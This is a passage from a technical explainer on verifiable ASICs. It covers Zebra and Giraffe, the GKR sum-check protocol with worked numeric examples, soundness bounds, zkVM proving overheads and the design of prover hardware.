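Each step also swaps two values if the current bit of v is 1. Additions and multiplications can do this, since a + s(b − a) is a when the bit s is 0 and b when it is 1. The designers instead added a multiplexer gate, which passes on either its left or its right input depending on a selector bit. For efficiency, all multiplexer gates in a layer share one selector, so every multiplication in a run must use the same v. This works for a web server that uses one secret key with many clients, but not for uses that need a new v each time. Giraffe later loosened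 the restriction. In the Giraffe paper's test, each copy of the circuit handled 20 different values of v, though all copies had to share the same 20.

### Slicing and squashing

Zebra's designers made these changes by hand. Giraffe's compiler makes some of them automatically for programs written in a restricted form of C. The compiler must be able to determine in advance how many times each loop will run, and the program can't use recursion or function pointers. Giraffe also works on many identical copies of a circuit at once, which spreads the precomputation across them.

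Slicing divides a program between the prover and the verifier. The compiler first replaces each function call with the function's code. It then turns stretches of consecutive statements into circuits and estimates the resources needed to prove each one. It picks non-overlapping slices that should save a lot of resources, though they may not be the best possible set. The verifier executes simple leftover statements itself, and the compiler searches inside larger ones, such as the branches of an "if", for more slices. The compiler outputs a verifier program that runs the local parts and exchanges values with the prover.

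Wahby and colleagues tested this on programs with two blocks of arithmetic. In one block, only 5% of the gates were multiplications, and the compiler never sent it to the prover. The other block was worth sending once multiplications made up more than about 20% of its gates. This is because multiplications take a lot of work to execute, while the verifier's work depends on the size of the circuit and not on the type of gates. When the two blocks were the branches of an "if", the sliced program evaluated the condition first and ran only the branch it needed.

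In a more realistic test, the program searched for a pattern in an image stored at two resolutions. It matched a coarse pattern against the low-resolution version, picked the most promising region of the high-resolution version and searched there for a finer pattern. The two searches are mostly NTTs and suit a prover. Picking the region is a memory look-up at a computed address, so the verifier did that step itself. Neither Zebra nor Giraffe could have handled the whole program as one circuit.

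Squashing reduces the depth of circuits for long loops in which each iteration needs the result of the last. For example, a loop that repeats the same 20-layer computation 1,024 times would be 20,480 layers deep as a single circuit. The compiler can cut it into 32 chunks of 32 iterations and lay them side by side, as 32 copies of a 640-layer circuit. The prover still runs the loop in order, and it sends the verifier the values at the end of each chunk. The verifier uses these as the inputs of the next chunk, so if every chunk is correct, the whole loop is too. With more chunks, the verifier has fewer layers to check but more values to read, so the compiler chooses a number that balances the two.

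These methods only modestly extend the range of provable programs, and Wahby and colleagues called them a small first step. Slicing can't make unsuitable code provable, and many copies of a sliced program must still run in parallel.

### Proving the work of a general processor

A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) uses one set of equations for a whole processor, usually one with the open RISC-V instruction set, instead of a separate circuit for each program. "Zero-knowledge" refers to proofs that hide the details of the computation, though a verifiable ASIC doesn't need to hide them.

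Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe how it works:

1. A compiler turns the program into RISC-V instructions, and the zkVM runs them.
2. The zkVM records every step in a table called the execution trace. Each row shows one instruction and the values it read and wrote.
3. The equations state what each row must satisfy. They are the same for every program.
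4. The prover produces a short proof that the trace satisfies all the equations, and the verifier checks it without seeing the trace.

For example, an instruction that adds two 32-bit numbers a and b should write r, their sum modulo 2³². In a large enough field, the prover can supply a carry c as a hint, and the equations require a + b = r + 2³² × c and c × (c − 1) = 0. Table look-ups confirm that r consists of four valid bytes. Every other instruction needs a similar translation.

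Modern zkVMs split the trace into several linked tables (Cui, Wen and colleagues, *ZK-Tracer*, 2026). A central table records the sequence of instructions, and others handle arithmetic, memory and the program's code. Look-ups between the tables confirm, for instance, that an instruction came from the program and that a value read from memory was the last one written there.

Mistakes are easy to make in hundreds of thousands of equations. Wen and colleagues tested six leading zkVMs and found 14 previously unknown bugs, which the developers have fixed. The most dangerous type of bug lets a prover prove an execution that the instruction set forbids. A proof for a program in a zkVM can therefore be trusted only if these equations are correct, whereas a hand-written circuit for an NTT is small enough for a person to inspect.

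### What generality costs in 2026

The computation needed to prove ordinary programs has fallen quickly. In 2025, a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* put the overhead of Jolt, a zkVM that a16z crypto develops, at just under 100,000 times the work of running the program, and the overhead of competing zkVMs at around a million times. By September 2026, Jolt's overhead was down to roughly 10,000 times, according to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*. Jolt proved over 2 million processor cycles per second on a laptop, or over 10 million with the laptop's graphics processor (GPU). At those rates, proving 3 billion cycles, about a second's work for one core of a modern processor, takes 25 minutes without the GPU or 5 minutes with it. The prover also needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, or 200 gigabytes for a billion cycles.

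In 2026, Cui and colleagues still put the slowdown at hundreds of thousands to millions of times, but that figure probably reflects older systems. They found that running the program and recording the trace took 20–30% of total proving time in the zkVM they measured.

Most of the competition is over Ethereum, a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. One block takes more than 600 million RISC-V cycles (The Block, *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*). In May 2025 the company Succinct needed 200 GPUs to prove a block before the next one arrived, and by November it needed 16 (Succinct, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*). Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026) reports an average of 5 seconds per block with a preview version of another zkVM, OpenVM. In October 2026 ZKsync's prover handled 7,200 consecutive blocks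 on a single GPU, each in under 12 seconds (EconoTimes, *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*, 2026). The computers that validate Ethereum don't yet rely on such proofs. During an Ethereum Foundation trial that month, a research engineer advised that they keep executing the transactions themselves (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026).

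Programs that get less attention from developers can be much slower. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running a small C compiler inside the zkVM RISC Zero. On a workstation with two older GPUs, compiling a randomly generated source file and proving the compilation took 57 to 979 seconds, with a median of 79. The largest file was 83 kilobytes.

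An overhead of 10,000 could still be too high for the principal of a verifiable ASIC, even though the energy gap between 350 nm and 7 nm is 125,000-fold. The overhead is relative to running the program on a processor, but the native baseline is a dedicated chip, which uses far less energy for the same task. The prover would also need a lot of memory and cryptographic circuitry. Even a16z crypto considers it impossible for a general prover to match hand-tuned ones at every task, and compares this to expecting a processor to match a purpose-built ASIC.

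### Signs that a computation is unsuitable

A designer can find out early by compiling the program into a circuit and comparing the number of gates with the number of instructions a processor would need. For a prover like Zebra's or Giraffe's, some features are bad signs even before that:

- The program compares numbers, manipulates bits or computes memory addresses at nearly every step, as a sorting program does.
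- Its results depend on integers wrapping around or on the rounding of decimal fractions.
- Most of its operations are additions, which the baseline chip can do cheaply.
- It is one long chain of different steps, and the buyer rarely has many inputs to process at once. Squashing helps only when the steps repeat.
- It does little work for each number it reads or writes. To check the sum of two long lists, for instance, the verifier has to read both lists and the result, and by then it could have done the additions itself.
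- The length of its loops depends on the data. The circuit then needs room for the longest possible run, and every shorter run pays for the unused gates.
- The buyer expects to change the program. The verifier can switch to a new circuit if someone supplies new precomputed values, but the buyer would have to pay for a new prover chip. In 2016 a full set of masks for the most advanced factories cost several million dollars.

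## How the proof works, round by round

Once the computation is a layered circuit, Zebra's prover and verifier check it with a version of the GKR protocol. GKR stands for Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, whose *Delegating Computation* (2017) is the full version of a 2008 paper. The verifier picks random numbers and queries the prover about each layer, from the output back to the input. Most of the queries are part of sum-check, an older procedure for proving the value of a long sum.

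### One round of sum-check

Suppose a prover claims that 3·5 + 2·7 = 29, in the field of integers modulo 97. The line L(t) = 3 − t has the value 3 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. The line R(t) = 5 + 2t has the values 5 and 7 at the same points. Their product is a quadratic,

F(t) = (3 − t)(5 + 2t) = 15 + t − 2t²,

whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms of the sum, F(0) = 15 and F(1) = 14. The round goes like this:

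1. The prover sends a quadratic, which should be F.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 29.
3. The verifier picks a random t from the 97 elements of the field, say 10, and evaluates the quadratic there. It gets 15 + 10 − 200 = −175, which is 19 modulo 97.
4. The verifier works out F(10) for itself from the two lines. L(10) = −7 and R(10) = 25, and their product is again −175, or 19, so it accepts.

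A prover that claims 30 can't send F, because 15 + 14 isn't 30. It has to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, since their difference has at most two roots. One of the best choices is G(t) = 40 + 61t + 83t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 87, which add up to 127, or 30 modulo 97, so it passes step 2. But it agrees with F only at t = 2 and t = 3. At t = 10 it gives 26 and the two lines give 19, so the verifier rejects. The verifier accepts the false claim for 2 of the 97 possible values of t, or about 2% of the time. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 97, the chance is below one in 10¹⁸.

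### Longer sums

The proof saves the verifier no work on a sum of two terms, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. In a sum of 2ᵐ terms, each term is labeled with m bits, and a polynomial P in m variables is chosen so that its value at each label is the corresponding term. In the first round, the prover keeps the first variable free and sums P over all 0 and 1 values of the other variables, which gives a polynomial F₁ in one variable. The verifier checks that F₁(0) + F₁(1) equals the claimed sum, then picks a random challenge r₁ and sends it to the prover.

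The claim is now that P adds up to F₁(r₁) when its first variable is fixed at r₁. That sum has half as many terms, and the second round repeats the process on it. After m rounds every variable has a random value, and the verifier needs only the value of P at (r₁, ..., rₘ). A sum of 2²⁸ terms, about 268 million, takes 28 rounds.

If a round starts with a false claim, the next claim is also false unless the random challenge is a point where the prover's false polynomial agrees with the true one. The chance of that is at most the polynomial's degree divided by |F|, the number of elements in the field. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds these chances over the rounds, so the error for 28 rounds with quadratics is at most 56/|F|.

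Sum-check dates from around 1990 and is still widely used. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (Mo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes sum-check and the number theoretic transform as the two basic building blocks of current proof systems.

After this procedure, the verifier still needs the value of P at a random point. In the small example, it could compute this value because it knew the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7. But in a circuit, the terms depend on the outputs of gates, which the verifier would have to run the circuit to learn.

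### A table of values as a polynomial

In a layer of G gates, each gate has a label of b = log₂ G bits. A function V gives the output of the gate with each label, so V is just a table of G numbers. Its multilinear extension, written Ṽ, is a polynomial in b variables that equals V at every label and in which no variable has a power above 1. There is exactly one such polynomial for each table. For a table with two entries it is the straight line through them, so L above is the extension of the table (3, 2). For the four numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, with the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, it is

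Ṽ(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 2x(1 − y) + 7xy.

At any label, one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the sum equals the table's entry for that label. Larger tables work the same way: each product has a factor x for each 1 in its label and 1 − x for each 0.

Unlike the table, the extension also has values at points that aren't labels, such as (13, 15). Wahby and colleagues describe such a value in the Giraffe paper as a digest of the whole layer, because changing any entry changes the extension at almost every point. If the first entry were 4 instead of 3, the extension would change by (1 − x)(1 − y), which is zero modulo 97 at only 193 of the 9,409 possible points. In general, the extensions of two different tables agree on at most a fraction b/|F| of all points.

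The protocol first uses this property to reduce checking the whole output to checking one number. The prover returns an output y, which may contain thousands of numbers. The verifier picks a random point q₀ and evaluates the extension of y there. If the true output layer's extension has the same value at q₀, then y is almost certainly correct.

### From one layer to the next

Zebra's designers number the layers backwards, so that layer 0 holds the outputs and layer d the inputs. Two functions describe how layer i − 1 connects to layer i. The first, addᵢ(g, u, v), is 1 if gate g in layer i − 1 adds the outputs of gates u and v in layer i, and 0 otherwise. The second, multᵢ, does the same for multiplication gates. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), whose refinements both Zebra and Giraffe build on, calls such functions wiring predicates. These predicates depend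 on the circuit but not on the input.

Like the tables of gate values, the wiring predicates have multilinear extensions, here called Aᵢ and Mᵢ. The equation at the centre of the protocol is

Ṽᵢ₋₁(q) = Σ [ Aᵢ(q, u, v) × (Ṽᵢ(u) + Ṽᵢ(v)) + Mᵢ(q, u, v) × Ṽᵢ(u) × Ṽᵢ(v) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels u and v in layer i. If q is the label of a gate, every term vanishes except the one for that gate's two inputs, and the equation says only that the gate adds or multiplies them. But both sides are multilinear in q, so since they agree at every label they agree at every other point as well.

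The right-hand side is a sum of G² terms in 2b variables, which suits sum-check. Each variable appears once in a wiring extension and once in a gate value, so each round's polynomial is a quadratic, and three numbers describe it. The original GKR protocol also summed over g, which gave G³ terms and 3b variables. Justin Thaler later removed g from the sum, which cut the prover's running time, the number of rounds and the communication by about a third, according to Wahby and colleagues.

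After the 2b rounds, the random challenges form two points in layer i, w₀ from the first b challenges and w₁ from the rest. To finish the sum-check, the verifier needs the values of Aᵢ and Mᵢ at these points, which someone it trusts can compute beforehand. It also needs Ṽᵢ(w₀) and Ṽᵢ(w₁), which the prover supplies. The verifier checks that these two values are consistent with the last round, but they may still be false, so it now has two claims to check about layer i instead of one about layer i − 1.

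Following up both claims would double the number of claims at every layer, to more than a million after 20 layers. The verifier therefore merges them into one. The points w₀ + t(w₁ − w₀) form a line through w₀ (at t = 0) and w₁ (at t = 1). Along this line, Ṽᵢ is a polynomial H(t) of degree at most b, and the two numbers the prover has just sent are H(0) and H(1). The prover sends b − 1 more values of H, which together with the first two determine the polynomial. The verifier then picks a random τ and continues with the single claim that Ṽᵢ equals H(τ) at the point where t = τ.

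Repeating this for every layer turns the claim about the output into a claim about the input. The verifier has the input, so it evaluates the input's extension at the final point and accepts if the result matches the claimed value.

For a layer of 16,384 gates, the prover sends 99 numbers: three in each of 28 rounds, the two claimed values, and 13 more points on the line. Over 20 layers, it sends 1,980. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which studies proofs generated by LLM agents, uses GKR over the same prime, 2⁶¹ − 1, and nearly the same sequence of messages, but its prover sends the three coefficients of each quadratic instead of three of its values.

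### A complete run on three gates

The sum 3·5 + 2·7 also makes a small layered circuit. The inputs are 3, 5, 2 and 7, labeled as above. Layer 1 has two multiplication gates, which output 15 and 14, and layer 0 has a single addition gate. The prover claims that the output is 29. Because there is only one output, the verifier doesn't need a random point q₀.

The extension of layer 1 is Ṽ₁(t) = 15 − t. The addition gate reads gates 0 and 1, so the extension of its wiring predicate is (1 − u)v. The claim is then that the sum of (1 − u) × v × (30 − u − v) over the four combinations of u and v is 29. All arithmetic is modulo 97.

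1. The prover leaves u open and sends (1 − t)(29 − t). The values at 0 and 1 are 29 and 0, which add up to 29. The verifier picks the challenge 10, where the quadratic is −171, or 23.
2. The prover fixes u at 10, leaves v open and sends −9t(20 − t). The values at 0 and 1 are 0 and −171, which add up to 23. The verifier picks the challenge 4, where the quadratic is −576, or 6.
3. The prover sends Ṽ₁(10) = 5 and Ṽ₁(4) = 11. The verifier works out the wiring value, (1 − 10) × 4 = −36, and multiplies it by 5 + 11. The result is −576, or 6, as it should be.
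4. The line from 10 to 4 gives H(t) = 5 + 6t. The verifier picks τ = 2, which corresponds to the point −2, and the claim becomes Ṽ₁(−2) = 17.

At the point −2, the two gates in layer 1 have the weights 3 and −2, and indeed 3 × 15 − 2 × 14 = 17. The verifier can't check this directly without multiplying the inputs itself, so the protocol goes down another layer. An input's label has two bits, so there are four variables and four rounds:

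| Round | F(0) | F(1) | F(2) | Required F(0) + F(1) | Challenge | F(challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 69 | 54 | 17 | 5 | 66 |
| 2 | 66 | 0 | 86 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 72 | 33 | 7 | 59 |
| 4 | 0 | 59 | 26 | 59 | 6 | 41 |

The prover sends the three values in each row, and the verifier uses them to compute the quadratic's value at the challenge. That value is the sum required in the next row. The challenges form the points (5, 3) and (7, 6), where the prover claims that the input's extension equals 49 and 37. The wiring value is −24, and −24 × 49 × 37 is 41 modulo 97, which matches the last entry in the table.

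For the line between the two points, the prover sends one more value, H(2) = 61. The verifier picks τ = 4, which gives the point (13, 15) and the claimed value H(4) = 23. It then puts x = 13 and y = 15 into the formula for the extension of 3, 5, 2 and 7. The result is 605, which reduces to 23 and matches the claimed value, so the verifier accepts the output 29 without having computed 3·5 or 2·7.

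If the prover had claimed 30 instead, its first quadratic would have been false. Unless a challenge happened to hide the error, every later claim would also have been false, including the final one about the input, which the verifier would have rejected.

### Why the prover must not know the next challenge

The prover must commit to each answer before it learns the challenge that tests it. In the one-round example, a prover that knew the verifier would pick t = 10 could claim 30 and send 87 + 52t − 2t². The values at 0 and 1 are 87 and 40, which sum to 30 modulo 97. At t = 10 the quadratic equals 19, as F does, so the verifier would be certain to accept the false sum. The same trick works on the merging step if the prover knows τ before it sends the values on the line.

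A challenge only has to stay secret from the prover until the prover has sent its answer for that round. The verifier must then reveal it, because the prover needs it for the next round. The verifier can draw all of its challenges long before the run. The points where it needs the wiring extensions depend only on these random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that a verifier could compute the wiring values offline, before it knows the input, and Zebra relies on this.

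Challenges prepared in advance are risky to reuse. Zebra's designers want to reduce the preparation work per verifier by giving the same values to many verifiers, each with its own prover. A malicious prover could then try to pass the challenges it has seen to other provers. For example, if rejected runs affect which inputs the other provers receive, it might cause rejections in a pattern that encodes the challenges. Wahby and colleagues therefore require an operator with several provers to respond to any rejection by treating all the prepared values the rejecting verifier has seen as disclosed and no longer using them.

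In a one-message proof, the verifier can't wait for each of the prover's messages before sending a challenge, so the prover computes each challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far. Liang and colleagues stress that the hash must cover the entire preceding exchange, including the message the challenge will test.

### The chance of accepting a wrong output

For the protocol that Zebra uses, the soundness error is less than

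ε = (⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d · log G) / |F|,

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of gates in each layer and |F| the number of elements in the field. The logarithms are to base 2, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Each part of the formula corresponds to a step of the protocol:

- The verifier compares the claimed output with the true one at a single random point. Two different outputs can agree there with probability at most ⌈log |y|⌉/|F|.
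- Each layer has 2 log G rounds of sum-check with quadratics, which adds 4 log G.
- Merging two claims uses a polynomial of degree at most log G, which adds another log G per layer.

For a circuit with 20 layers of 2¹⁴ gates each and 2¹⁴ outputs, the numerator is 14 + 5 × 20 × 14 = 1,414. Dividing by 2⁶¹ − 1 gives an error of at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The three-gate example would have an error of up to 15/97, or about 15%.

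Suppose a chip makes 10,000 runs a second and returns a wrong output every time. If the operator ignored the rejections and kept it running, the verifier would accept a wrong output about once in 5,000 years, and the chance of even one such acceptance in ten years would be less than 0.2%. If a Trojan waits for one particular input and then corrupts a single output, the chance that the verifier accepts that output is at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Otherwise the verifier rejects it, which exposes the Trojan. These figures assume that the challenges are unpredictable in every run.

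The error depends far more on the size of the field than on the size of the circuit. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the error, while each extra bit in the prime halves it. Many newer provers use primes of about 31 bits because the arithmetic takes less computation. With a prime of that size, about 2.1 billion, the same circuit would have an error of 7 × 10⁻⁷, and the chip that is always wrong could get an output accepted every two and a half minutes. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) describes the usual remedy. The circuit still works in the small field, but the verifier draws its challenges from a larger field that contains it. Kim's larger field has p⁴ elements, about 2 × 10³⁷, each consisting of four numbers from the small field.

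Kim also merges claims differently from Zebra. The verifier multiplies the second claim by a random number, adds it to the first and carries the result to the next layer. This adds only 1 to the numerator for each layer, where Zebra's line adds log G, and the prover doesn't have to send extra values, but the verifier needs the wiring extensions at two points. With Zebra's quadratics, this method would reduce the error in the example above from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the amount of work is a better reason to choose between the methods than the error.

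Computers can now check much of the reasoning behind the formula. Kim used the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to verify the bound on how likely a false claim is to go undetected through the chain of layers, although the step from that bound to the verifier's exact checks is proved on paper. Kim also cites complexitylib, a library for the proof checker Lean that contains proofs of the completeness and soundness of GKR for layered circuits of additions and multiplications.

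The bound holds whatever the prover's computing power, because a false quadratic agrees with the true one at no more than two points. Many other proof systems are secure only if the prover can't solve some hard cryptographic problem. Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about a dishonest prover's abilities, and Zebra's protocol inherits this property. The complete Zebra system is slightly weaker, because it keeps its prepared values in encrypted storage and expands many of the challenges from a short random seed. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can't break encryption. If it could, it might predict the challenges, and the bound would no longer apply.

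### How much work each side does

The previous section compared direct execution with the verifier's work during a run. For the protocol that Zebra starts from, Wahby and colleagues also give the growth of the preparation and of the prover's work, again without constant factors. Here |x| is the number of inputs:

| Task | Growth of the work |
|---|---|
| Running the circuit directly | d · G |
| Verifier, during a run | d · log G + \|x\| + \|y\| |
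| Preparing the verifier's values for one run | d · G |
| Prover | d · G · log G |

The verifier does little work per layer because it handles only a few numbers in each of 2 log G rounds. Its largest task is usually evaluating the extensions of the output and the input. The preparatory work grows as fast as the computation itself, so it is worth doing only if many runs or verifiers can share it.

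The prover's figure is less obvious, because the sum for each layer has G² terms. Calculating the quadratics naively would take work proportional to G³ · log G, which is about 6 × 10¹³ for a layer of 16,384 gates. But the wiring predicates are zero for nearly all pairs of labels, so Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler, who built the first implementation of GKR in 2012, could rewrite the sum with one term per gate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out that the prover can calculate this shorter sum because it has already run the circuit and stored every gate's value. The prover calculates three values of the quadratic in each round, so over 28 rounds every gate contributes 84 terms. Each term takes several operations, which helps explain why proving takes so much more work than computing, even in this efficient family of protocols.

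Zebra's prover does more work than the table shows, by another factor of log G. Its designers accepted this so that the chip could calculate the extra points on the line during the sum-check rounds rather than afterwards.

Giraffe handles its N identical copies of a circuit with a version of the protocol that Thaler introduced in 2013. Each gate's label has two parts, one for the copy and one for the gate's position within it. The wiring is the same in every copy, so the wiring predicates use only the position, and the preparation grows with d · G regardless of N. The soundness error rises slightly, to (⌈log |y|⌉ + 6d · log(G · N))/|F|. With 64 copies of the circuit above, it is about 10⁻¹⁵.

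In Thaler's version, the prover's work grew as d · N · G · log G. Wahby and colleagues reduced it for Giraffe by changing the order of the variables. Thaler's prover started with the bits for the gates' positions, so it had to go through all N copies in each of 2 log G rounds. Giraffe's prover starts with the bits that select the copy. Each challenge halves the number of copies left in the sum, so these rounds take work proportional to N·G/2, N·G/4 and so on, which adds up to less than N·G. The remaining 2 log G rounds cover the equivalent of a single copy. The total work grows as d · (N · G + G · log G). When N is much larger than log G, the prover's work is proportional to the number of gates in all the copies and is about ten times the work of running them. Wahby and colleagues estimate that the change would make typical software provers of this kind, with at least 2¹⁸ gates per layer,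 at least 18 times faster.

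## Designing the proof circuits inside the chip

Zebra's prover is a set of circuit blocks called sub-provers, one for each layer of the arithmetic circuit. Each sub-prover evaluates the gates in its layer and later responds to the verifier's queries about them. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication in the finite field. Wahby and colleagues therefore focused on arranging many copies of two small circuits, an adder and a multiplier, so that as many as possible work at once and numbers don't travel far across the chip.

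In each run, the sub-prover that reads the input computes its gates first and passes the results to the next, and so on until the last one produces the output. The proof runs in reverse order, starting with the sub-prover for the output layer. It completes its sum-check rounds with the verifier, then sends the sub-prover for the preceding layer the point at which the next claim must hold. Because of this reversal, each sub-prover must store its results until it proves its layer. With 20 layers of 16,384 gates, the chip stores 327,680 numbers for each run in progress.

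### Inside a sub-prover

In the previous section's example, two gates multiplied 3 by 5 and 2 by 7, modulo 97. The prover had to support the claim that the extension of their outputs equals 17 at the point −2, and in the first round it sent the values 45, 69 and 54. A sub-prover like Zebra's would calculate them as follows:

1. Each gate has its own circuit, a gate prover, which stores a weight. This starts as the gate's weight at the point −2, so it is 3 for the first gate and −2 for the second.
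2. Each gate prover multiplies its weight by a factor that depends on t and by the values of its two inputs, with the left one also adjusted for t. It does this for t = 0, 1 and 2. The first gate prover gets 45, 0 and −15, and the second gets 0, −28 and −28.
3. A tree of adders sums the results for each t. The sums are 45, −28 and −43, or 45, 69 and 54 modulo 97.
4. The verifier's challenge, 5, arrives. Each gate prover multiplies its weight by 1 − 5 or by 5, depending on one bit in the label of its left input. The new weights are −12 and −10.

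The adder tree repeatedly adds the results in pairs, so it needs only 14 steps for 16,384 gates. All the gate provers work in parallel, and each one handles the three values of t at the same time. An earlier implementation on a graphics processor ran only the gates in parallel. The extra parallelism is easy on a custom chip because three circuits can read the same stored weight through wires, while with a conventional memory they would have to read it one after another.

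The gate provers also need the values of the layer's inputs, which come from a table that shrinks by half in each round. In the example, the table starts as 3, 5, 2 and 7, with labels 00, 01, 10 and 11. When a challenge r arrives, the sub-prover takes each pair of entries a and b whose labels differ only in the first bit and replaces them with (1 − r)a + rb. With r = 5, the entries 3 and 2 become −2, and 5 and 7 become 15. With the next challenge, 3, those two become 49, the value the prover sent for the point (5, 3).

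In software, this table would sit in random-access memory (RAM), and each gate would look up the entries it needs. Thousands of gate provers sharing one memory would have to queue. Zebra instead keeps the table in about as many registers as there are gates, with fixed wires from each pair of entries to the register that holds the result. But because the table shrinks, a gate prover needs an entry from a different register in each round. The entries therefore pass through a tree of multiplexers, called a shuffle tree. They enter at several levels, and the gate provers read from a different level in each round.

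After the last round, the prover has to send extra values for the step that merges two claims. In the example there is only one, the value 61 at the point (9, 9). Earlier provers calculated such values after the last challenge, and the verifier had to wait for them. Zebra starts as soon as part of the point is known. The third challenge fixes the first coordinate at 9, so the sub-prover multiplies the original entries 3, 5, 2 and 7 by −8, −8, 9 and 9. The fourth fixes the second coordinate, also at 9, so the sub-prover multiplies the results by −8, 9, −8 and 9 and adds them to get 255, which is 61 modulo 97.

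This method takes more work in total, about 3 million multiplications for a layer of 16,384 gates, but most of it happens during the rounds. Each gate has a ring of registers that feeds the partial products to a single multiplier one at a time. The sub-prover reuses the adder tree for the final sums, since the tree is idle by then.

Each block signals to its neighbours when its results are ready, since a gate prover for a multiplication takes longer than one for an addition. A central controller handles only the points where all the blocks have to wait anyway, such as the exchange of messages with the verifier.

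### One sub-prover or twenty

A chip for a 20-layer circuit could have one physical sub-prover that handles the layers in turn, instead of 20. This uses the least area, but the chip finishes only one run in the time it takes to compute and prove all 20 layers.

With 20 sub-provers, one per layer, the chip can work as a pipeline. While one sub-prover works on the output layer of the latest run, the next works on the layer below it for the previous run, and so on. Each run takes as long to prove as before, but the chip finishes a run every time it would otherwise have proved a single layer. Throughput and the total area of the sub-provers both rise by a factor of 20. Intermediate designs are also possible, such as ten sub-provers that handle two layers each.

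Widening a layer increases the sub-prover's area much more than its running time. When Wahby and colleagues synthesised sub-provers with a 45 nm library, one for 16 gates took up 8.8 mm² and needed 682 clock cycles per layer, while one for 128 gates took up 66.1 mm² and needed 1,358 cycles. Eight times as many gates needed about 7.5 times the area but only twice the time, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the width. Multipliers take up most of the area. The designers' cost model has seven per gate, each about ten times the size of an adder.

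The prover only has to keep up with the verifier, which is made in an older factory. For a 1,024-point NTT, the designers modeled one physical sub-prover that handles all 20 layers and takes up about 22 mm² at 7 nm. It would finish a run every 18 microseconds, while the verifier takes 20. More sub-provers would mostly sit idle, and 20 of them would need about 440 mm², more than the designers' limit of 200 mm² per chip. For a 64-point transform, where the verifier is faster, they chose two sub-provers. The full pipeline therefore makes sense for narrow circuits with a fast verifier, but Zebra saves the most on other circuits.

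### Giraffe's shift register

Zebra needs a gate prover for every gate in a layer. Giraffe checks many copies of a circuit at once, so the same design would require too much hardware. With 1,024 copies of a circuit whose layers have 256 gates, a sub-prover would need 262,144 gate provers and about 1.8 million multipliers. Giraffe therefore has to reuse the same hardware, but on a small computation it should still be able to use spare chip area to run faster.

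The reordering of variables described in the previous section cuts the prover's work to about ten times the computation for large batches. According to the Giraffe paper by Wahby and colleagues, it also reduces the chip area needed for a given throughput by a factor of roughly log G, where G is the number of gates per layer in one copy. It saves less energy than area, because storage and communication use a lot of energy and the new order doesn't affect them.

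Most of the remaining work is halving tables, as in Zebra. Each gate position has a table with one entry per copy of the circuit, and Giraffe gives each table its own storage and small calculating circuit. Two multipliers and an adder can combine a pair of entries. The designers considered two ordinary ways to supply the calculating circuit with data. RAM would need circuitry to decode addresses, which takes area and energy, and RAM often limits throughput. A bank of registers with multipliers between every pair would process the whole table in one step, but it would again need more multipliers as the number of copies grew.

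Their solution was a new structure, the random-write shift register. The circuit can read only the first two locations. Whenever it writes a result, everything else moves forward by two places. Suppose a register holds a, b, c and d:

1. The circuit combines a and b and writes the result, ab, to the third location. At the same moment c and d move to the front, so the register holds c, d and ab.
2. It combines c and d and writes cd to the second location, while ab moves to the front. The register now holds ab and cd, in the right order for the next round.

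Reading needs no addresses, and the write locations follow a fixed sequence, so this design needs about as much hardware as a standard shift register. For more speed, the designer splits the table into halves, each with its own register and multipliers. The halves shrink in parallel to one entry each, and one extra step combines the two entries. The designer can split each half again in the same way.

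Because serial and parallel versions use the same parts, Giraffe's compiler can choose the amount of parallelism automatically from the circuit, the technology nodes and the available area. After the rounds for the copies, the remaining work is about the size of a single copy, and Giraffe uses a design similar to Zebra's for it. Wahby and colleagues report that Giraffe can handle computations 500 times larger than earlier verifiable ASICs could. One copy can have up to about 1.5 million gates.

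### The abandoned SNARK chip

Zebra's designers originally wanted to build a different system, and they began by studying Pinocchio and Zaatar. Pinocchio produces SNARKs, which are short proofs that the prover sends in one message and whose security rests on cryptographic assumptions. Zaatar is a related interactive system. Both are based on a construction called GGPR, after its creators' initials. SNARKs handle a wider range of programs than Zebra's protocol, but after several months the team had no design that could be physically built and would run reasonably fast.

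The first problem was parallelism. Zebra can prove one layer of one run while it proves another layer of the next, because each layer's proof depends only on the neighbouring layers. A GGPR prover also works in stages, but each stage covers the entire computation. The designers found these stages hard to pipeline, and pipelining them wouldn't have helped much.

GGPR provers also had poor locality. The degree of the polynomials they evaluate grows with the number of gates in the whole circuit, while in Zebra's protocol it grows with log G. In the 20-layer circuit above, the whole circuit has 327,680 gates and log G is 14. Zebra can also compute its evaluations incrementally from values stored nearby, but a GGPR prover has to reconstruct its high-degree polynomials from their values as well as evaluate them.

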